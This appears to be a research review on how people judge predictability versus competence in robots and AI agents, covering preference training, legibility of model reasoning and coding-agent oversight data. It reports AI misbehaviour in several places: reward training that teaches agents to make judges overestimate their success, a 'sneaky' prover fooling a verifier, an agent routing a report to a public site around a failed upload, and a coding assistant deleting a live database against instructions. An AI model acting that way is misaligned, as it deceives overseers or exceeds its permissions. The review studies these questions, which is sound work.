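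Each person watched 64 attempts. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of them. Its movement was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, which made six combinations, with ten people in each.

The researchers expected people to trust the more competent robot and leave it alone for longer. Instead, people were stricter with it.

| Average result | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time |
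|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people "corrected" | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Time before a correction, predictable motion | 14.3 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Time before a correction, legible motion | 14.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

People may have expected more of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, while giving the other robot more time to recover. Tiredness seems a less likely reason. The less competent robot did need help more often (48 times, compared with 16), but people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, and tiredness would produce the opposite pattern.

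Legible motion, which is meant to show people earlier where the arm is going, had no significant effect on how accurately they judged when to step in. However, a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups of ten. The robot's record influenced people's feedback much more clearly than the legibility of its movements did.

People's standards changed with the robot's success rate, so the same movement could get different feedback from people who had seen different robots. This makes corrections difficult to use for training. Many learning programs assume that a person approves of any movement they don't correct. Such a program would wrongly count about five of the less competent robot's failures per person as approved, and about five of the more competent robot's good movements per person as mistakes.

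### How choices become a trained agent

To turn choices into a training signal, engineers need a formula that connects them to how much people value each option. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a utility $u$, and the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

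This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. If the utilities are equal, each option wins half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time.

Suppose agent A succeeds at 80% of its tasks and judges rate its predictability at 3 out of 5. Agent B succeeds at 70% and gets a 5. Every percentage point of success adds 0.1 to an agent's utility, and every rating point adds 0.8. Then

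$$u_A = 0.1 \times 80 + 0.8 \times 3 = 10.4, \qquad u_B = 0.1 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 5 = 11.0$$

B's utility is higher by 0.6, so it wins about 65% of comparisons.

Now suppose the researchers display the success rates, and judges give success twice as much weight:

$$u_A = 0.2 \times 80 + 0.8 \times 3 = 18.4, \qquad u_B = 0.2 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 5 = 18.0$$

A is now ahead by 0.4 and wins about 60% of comparisons. The agents' behaviour and the judges' liking for predictability are the same as before, and only the weight the judges give to success has changed. The agents would tie if that weight were 0.16.

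In practice, engineers look for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, and then train an agent to earn the highest utility it can. This can greatly exaggerate a small majority. If an agent trained on the first set of choices could behave only like A or like B, and nothing else in the training held it back, it would always behave like B, even though 35% of the choices favoured A. A majority of 51% would have the same effect.

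Engineers also can't work out the weights from these choices. A 65% majority for B implies that its utility is about 0.6 higher, but judges who ignored success and gave each rating point a weight of 0.3 would produce the same majority. To separate the effects of success and predictability, engineers need to vary them independently, as in the toolbar experiment.

### What the training would achieve

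Choosing B over A means ten more failures in every hundred tasks. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the judges preferred B.

If the judges value predictability for its own sake, the training gives them something they want. A person may reasonably accept a few more failures from an agent that never surprises her. But in that case the judges should still prefer B when they know exactly how often it fails, and with the weights in the example they don't.

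Training on judges' preferences is riskier if they favour predictable agents because they take predictability as a sign of safety. Suppose A and B injure people equally often, but B looks safer because its movements are familiar. Engineers who train for B's behaviour then give up ten successes without reducing injuries. Further training could make things worse by teaching the agent to move even more reassuringly while it still grips too hard. If judges care about injuries, engineers should measure injuries and include them in the training directly.

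Under the coordination explanation, B may well be the more useful agent. Suppose A succeeds 80% of the time and B 70%, but a job gets done only if the agent succeeds and its human partner correctly anticipates what it will do. The partner anticipates A correctly 75% of the time and B 95%. If success and correct anticipation are independent, the team completes 60% of jobs with A and 66.5% with B. But if the company later lets B work alone at night, nobody needs to anticipate it, and its predictability no longer makes up for its ten fewer successes per hundred jobs.

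If the judges' preference came from how the question was asked, training an agent on it wastes competence. The judges would have chosen A, the more competent agent, if they had seen the success rates, and users of the trained agent will discover its failures themselves.

B wins 65% of comparisons in all four cases, so the engineers can't tell from the result which case they are in. An easy precaution would be to show the success rates to half of the judges. If the majority of that half went against B, as it does in the example, the engineers would know not to train on the other half's choices alone.

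Hiding information from judges can do more damage once training begins to exploit it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple cases mathematically. In one, an agent has to install software and the judge sees only a log. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. Training can then favour an agent that produces a long, detailed log to prove its success, although the judge would rather not read it. In other cases, training favours an agent that makes its judge overestimate how well it did. A robot whose judges see its movements but not its results could similarly learn to spend effort on looking sensible.

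### The cost of answers that people can check

The most accurate answers from language models are not always the easiest to check. Language model researchers call an answer "legible" if a reader can follow and verify it. "Checkable" is clearer here, because "legible" means something different when applied to movement.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but it started to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

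The researchers then trained the model together with a much smaller one, the *verifier*, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its "helpful" role, the large model earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect ones that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so it became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, which ended up about as easy to check as those from before the training. The model became much more accurate than it was at the start, but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy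 instead of 80%).

The less accurate model can be the better choice for someone who checks its work. Suppose a user spots nine in ten of the less accurate model's mistakes but none of the more accurate model's, and never rejects a correct answer. Out of 100 answers from each, she would unknowingly accept 4 wrong ones from the less accurate model and 20 from the more accurate one. With the less accurate model, she would also have to redo the 36 problems where she caught a mistake, so her choice should depend on whether a hidden mistake would be worse for her than the extra work.

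How easily a solution can be checked also depends on the judge and the time allowed. Forty-five seconds is not much time to check a long solution, and a teacher with ten minutes might be able to check one even if the model had no special training. The time limit, as part of how the study collects judgments, therefore also affects what the model learns to do.

Kim and Lee suggest that the tax arises partly because one model has to both find the answer and make it checkable. They trained one model only to solve problems and another, the "translator", to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. On a test of maths problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver's solutions, 56.9% for the translated ones and 22.3% for a model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's. However, Kim and Lee used a small, old model and did not test whether people found the translations easier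 to check. They also note that the lowest-scoring model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its poor result.

A translation also doesn't have to show how the solver found its answer. It can help a person check one result without helping her predict what the solver will do with the next problem.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy and clarity also conflict in newer models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the first part of the reasoning written by 12 models and had them continue it. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the weaker ones (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked second to last for helpfulness, but another of the most accurate ranked first, so the conflict isn't inevitable. Reasoning that helps a small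 language model may not help a person. They also tested reward models, which score answers during training in place of human judges, and found that the scores did not reliably favour the more helpful reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models for something closer to predictability in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's final output easier for a reader to predict. They applied it to a model whose reasoning had become less informative after training to keep it short. The new training restored part of the lost information without lowering accuracy, but the reasoning became longer again, which meant more reading and computing. Language models again did the judging, so people might find the longer text harder to use.

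Such drawbacks are difficult to compare between companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence that people can read their models' reasoning, but define and measure this differently. One method, from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), gives separate scores for whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. Confused reasoning can still get full marks for being easy to follow. The method also scores only problems that the model solved correctly, so a good score doesn't show whether people could follow the reasoning behind a wrong answer, when they would most need to.

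## What users and developers of deployed AI agents choose

Several of the studies of readable reasoning used language models in place of human readers. People who use agents for their own work judge them by rating them, correcting them and deciding how much to let them do alone. Many of these agents write software. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, changes code and runs commands until it finishes or needs help.

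### Ratings from people at work

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that can run on different language models. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of it on people's everyday work, using 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. The website assigned each new conversation to a version at random. Whenever the agent stopped, the website invited the user to give a rating of up to five stars.

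Changing the model affected user satisfaction more than changing how the agent worked. Users were about 6% more satisfied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% less satisfied with OpenAI's GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Having the agent write a task list for complex jobs and show it to the user raised satisfaction by 3.1%, or little more than a tenth of a star.

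Users did not always prefer the more capable model. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than its predecessor on four of seven benchmarks and worse on two. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven, but users still preferred Claude Sonnet 4.

| Kind of task | GPT-5's user rating compared with Claude Sonnet 4's | GPT-5's benchmark score compared with Claude Sonnet 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing automatic build and test checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
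| Fixing reported problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing a program from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Users preferred GPT-5 for the first three kinds of task, where success is usually easy to define because the code either passes its checks or doesn't. It did worst on new programs, where much depends on what the user has in mind. This pattern is only suggestive, since some rows are based on as few as 35 ratings.

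The benchmarks involve no real users, and most of the tasks are fully specified, so the scores mainly measure what an agent can do alone. GPT-5's users sent 32% fewer messages and uploaded code to their projects 16% less often, which may mean that they and the agent got less done together. If so, users preferred the model they got more done with and gave up nothing. Chen and colleagues infer that users care more about the finished work than about how the agent gets there. But a new model changes both the work and the process, and the researchers did not measure how well users could predict either.

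The evidence on the task list is just as hard to interpret. The agent was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user without the list, so the list may have improved the agent's work as well as showing people what was coming. An experiment could separate these effects by having the agent write the list in every session but showing it to only half of the users.

Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, mostly from people who had sent more messages. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict the missing ratings from signs such as the user's tone, and used the real ratings to correct its average error. Its predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29, but they narrowed the estimated difference between the two Claude models to between 2% and 8%, compared with −4% to +12% from real ratings alone. The benefit of the task list was also statistically significant only with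 the predictions.

### Agents that ask before they guess

An agent can avoid some misunderstandings by asking questions. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a fairly small model to do this. Another language model simulated users who gave vague instructions and had preferences about how the agent should communicate. The agent earned reward for solving the task and following these preferences. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer, but lost 0.1 for each one the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to study the code.

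Thirty-three people with programming experience then worked with the trained model, its untrained version and GPT-5 on 100 software problems, without knowing which was which.

| | Untrained model | Trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |

The training hardly changed how many problems the model solved, but people rated the trained model 0.30 points higher. They rated it almost as highly as GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved 14 more problems in every hundred. The raters could see a correct solution to each problem, so they could check whether an agent had failed. But they were paid the same regardless of the outcome and did not have to choose an agent for further work.

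Users seem to have liked being able to steer the agent. They learn something about what the agent intends from its questions, but their answers also change what it does, so this is evidence about controllability at least as much as predictability. The trained model asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, and users thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of sessions. They often thought GPT-5 asked too few, which may also help to explain its poor ratings on open-ended work in OpenHands. Some users complained that the trained model's questions were generic or excessive.

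Asking helped most when instructions were incomplete. In automated tests with vague instructions, training raised the model's success rate from 29% to about 36%. With complete instructions, the rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. The coordination explanation predicts this, because a user who has already described everything gains little from being asked.

### Approval and risk

If people want predictable agents because they fear harm, they should want warning of dangerous actions and care less about other actions. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants had given the researchers real information about themselves, including things they would not want colleagues or relatives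 to know. One version of the agent asked for approval before every message, another never asked, and a third asked only when a separate program detected something sensitive.

People felt more in control with the third version than with the one that always asked (estimated difference 0.48, 95% CI 0.09 to 0.84). They also trusted it more and worried less about their privacy. Trust and privacy concern did not differ significantly between the version that always asked and the one that never asked.

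Someone who approves every message can see exactly what the agent is about to send and change it, so if people wanted as much predictability and control as possible, they should have preferred this version. They may have found it tiring, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and wanted to know in advance only when something could go wrong. This supports the safety-proxy explanation. But the selective requests also showed people that the system could recognise private information, so they may have trusted it partly for its competence.

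More people noticed a leak of private information with the selective version (68%) than with the versions that always asked (62%) or never asked (58%). With at most 150 people in each group, a gap of six points could easily be chance. The detector also missed about one in six of the messages it should have caught, and people who had experienced a miss trusted the agent less. Users of a selective agent have to predict whether it will stop when it should, instead of predicting every message. The experiment did not vary how damaging a leak would be, so it can't show how preferences change as the stakes rise.

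People may ask for more control over an agent before they have used it than afterwards. In Fell's *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), 12 people in the UK helped design agents to represent them in decisions about household energy, such as choosing a tariff. At first, all favoured an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some expected to allow it more independence as it earned their trust. After helping with the design, most thought their agent represented them well, although its answers matched their own only some of the time. Trust may therefore grow without a good record to justify it, though 12 people are too few to show how common this is.

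An agent's mistakes also affect how much people let it do. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented 205 people with imaginary situations in which an assistant needed personal data. Fewer people let it share data automatically if it had made mistakes. Their decisions also depended on the kind of data and the situation.

Coding agents can delete software developers' data or expose their passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 21% often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let one use the internet or connected tools without close review. More developers gave agents high independence in testing (53%) than in security and compliance (39%). Both differences are in the direction the safety explanation predicts,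 but they are modest. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave agents, and differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%.

Two other results point the opposite way. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The second difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who know the risks may rely on other safeguards or be more willing to take risks. The survey asked developers about their own habits only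 once, so it can't show whether those habits began before they took on risky work or learned of a problem, or whether any harm resulted.

Developers stepped in more often to correct the agent than to prevent damage, which fits the coordination explanation better. Sixty-five per cent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% because it had changed more than they asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

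Developers in the survey also said what would persuade them to give agents more independence. Two thirds of the 175 answers mentioned more reliable work, which is mainly a matter of competence. About a third mentioned being able to see what the agent was doing and why, a third mentioned firm limits on what it could do, and a fifth mentioned being able to undo its mistakes.

Ninety developers also answered a second question, about the one thing they would fix or add. These developers mentioned limits in 32% of their answers about independence but only 12% of their answers about improvements. Mentions of visibility were also less common in the answers about improvements, at 14% compared with 28%, while reliability came up about equally often in both. Part of the difference may come from asking for only one thing, but here too the choice of question can change how important control and predictability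 seem.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent with adjustable independence and draws on a survey of developers, who did not want the same level of control all the time.

### What practised users do

Usage records avoid the problems of questionnaires. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed its settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

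Practised users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. The higher rate is nearly double the lower one but still less than one turn in ten, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this as not much more often.

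Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. That would fit the coordination explanation, since they may have learned where the agent tends to go wrong. It would also fit the safety explanation, since most of them have presumably seen it do little harm. But people who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. More interruptions may therefore just replace refusals.

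The increase in automatic approval could also happen without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent, and 200 of them always approve automatically while the other 800 never do. If all 200 but only 300 of the others are still using it after 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

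Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A more competent agent may need less correction, but the staff were also gaining experience and the product was changing. These records aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed to the drop.

Approvals of an agent's requests are poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that to judge a request, a developer has to consider both what the action could do and whether it belongs to the task. Many developers probably consider neither. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests.

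Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who were not working on their own projects had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the drop over a session suggests that repeated approval requests wear people out, as they may have in the group chat.

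Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. Evidently, they want to know what the agent is going to do when they can see it all at once and still change it. A rejection may be a request for improvements, so these figures don't show how much users dislike the plans.

People also seem to care more about deciding what an agent should do than how it should do it. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. People who knew the subject well gave the agent more to do at a time, with one message from an expert leading to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. They accepted long stretches of work without deciding each step, perhaps because they could specify the result clearly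 and recognise whether they had got it. However, a Claude model classified the decisions and the users' expertise by reading transcripts, so its errors affect both sets of figures.

Usage data are least reliable for comparing the results of settings that people chose for themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users who chose different settings may also have been doing different work. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence on this point, because it gave the testers and the automatic check the same commands.

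### When a familiar model disappears

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had been using GPT-4o for over a year. Users protested, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers go back to the old model.

The protest shows that some people preferred a familiar model to one that did better on tests of ability, but not that they preferred it because they could predict it. Many missed GPT-4o's warm tone. Others objected to losing their choice of model, since ChatGPT now picked between versions of GPT-5 automatically. Some may have had to learn a new pattern of errors, as the workers in the Marvin experiment did. OpenAI changed the model, its tone and the menu on the same day, so their effects are impossible to separate.

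People who protest are also a self-selected group, since those who liked GPT-5 or noticed no difference had little reason to write about it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because free users could no longer choose it.

A company could learn much more by replacing a model with a more capable one for a random half of its users, keeping the tone and menu the same. After a month, it could let all of them choose between the two models. Each half should tend to choose the model it has been using if people mainly want what they are used to, while both halves should choose the new one if they want the more capable model.

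### What developers write down

Developers also have to decide how much an agent should rely on fixed rules, which make it easier to predict, and how much on judgment. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours judgment, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it acknowledges that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to get around by manipulation, so it keeps a few absolute ones for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as helping someone to make biological weapons.

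OpenAI's Model Spec concentrates on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of a company that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Within those limits, companies and users can change many of the model's default behaviours. The ranking is mainly about control, but anyone who knows it can also predict which instruction the model should follow when two conflict.

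In its draft code of September 2026, Microsoft accepts a direct loss of competence by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. When Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. An agent that followed a rule like Microsoft's would have left the report undelivered, and a measure that counted only completed tasks would have given it a lower score for this.

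These documents record what companies want from their models, which may differ from what users would choose. A written rule also makes an agent predictable only if the agent follows it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Consistency apart from accuracy

To find out whether agents behave the same way each time, Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempt every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for airline customer service. The researchers measured the consistency of the results as

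$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. A task adds most to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and nothing if it succeeds half the time.

Of the two agents that each complete seven out of ten weekly tasks, the one that always fails at the same three scores 1. If the other has a 70% chance of success at every task, its score over many weeks is $(2 \times 0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

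None of the models was very consistent, and reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could affect whether some models succeeded.

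Recent models have become better at estimating how likely they are to succeed, but this doesn't necessarily help users predict individual failures. If an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them, it has estimated its success rate perfectly, but users can't tell from its confidence which tasks it will fail. On the general assistant tasks, the models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures has not noticeably improved.

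The severity of failures also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adopts the same categories, notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, since a correct result can hide a dangerous step.

No users took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether people notice consistency or would give anything up for it. To find out, researchers could use the results to choose two agents with equal accuracy but very different consistency, have people work with both for several weeks, and then let them choose one to keep.

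Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. This depends on how well the person checks, and the testers who were supposed to check commands let through more than 86% of the dangerous ones.
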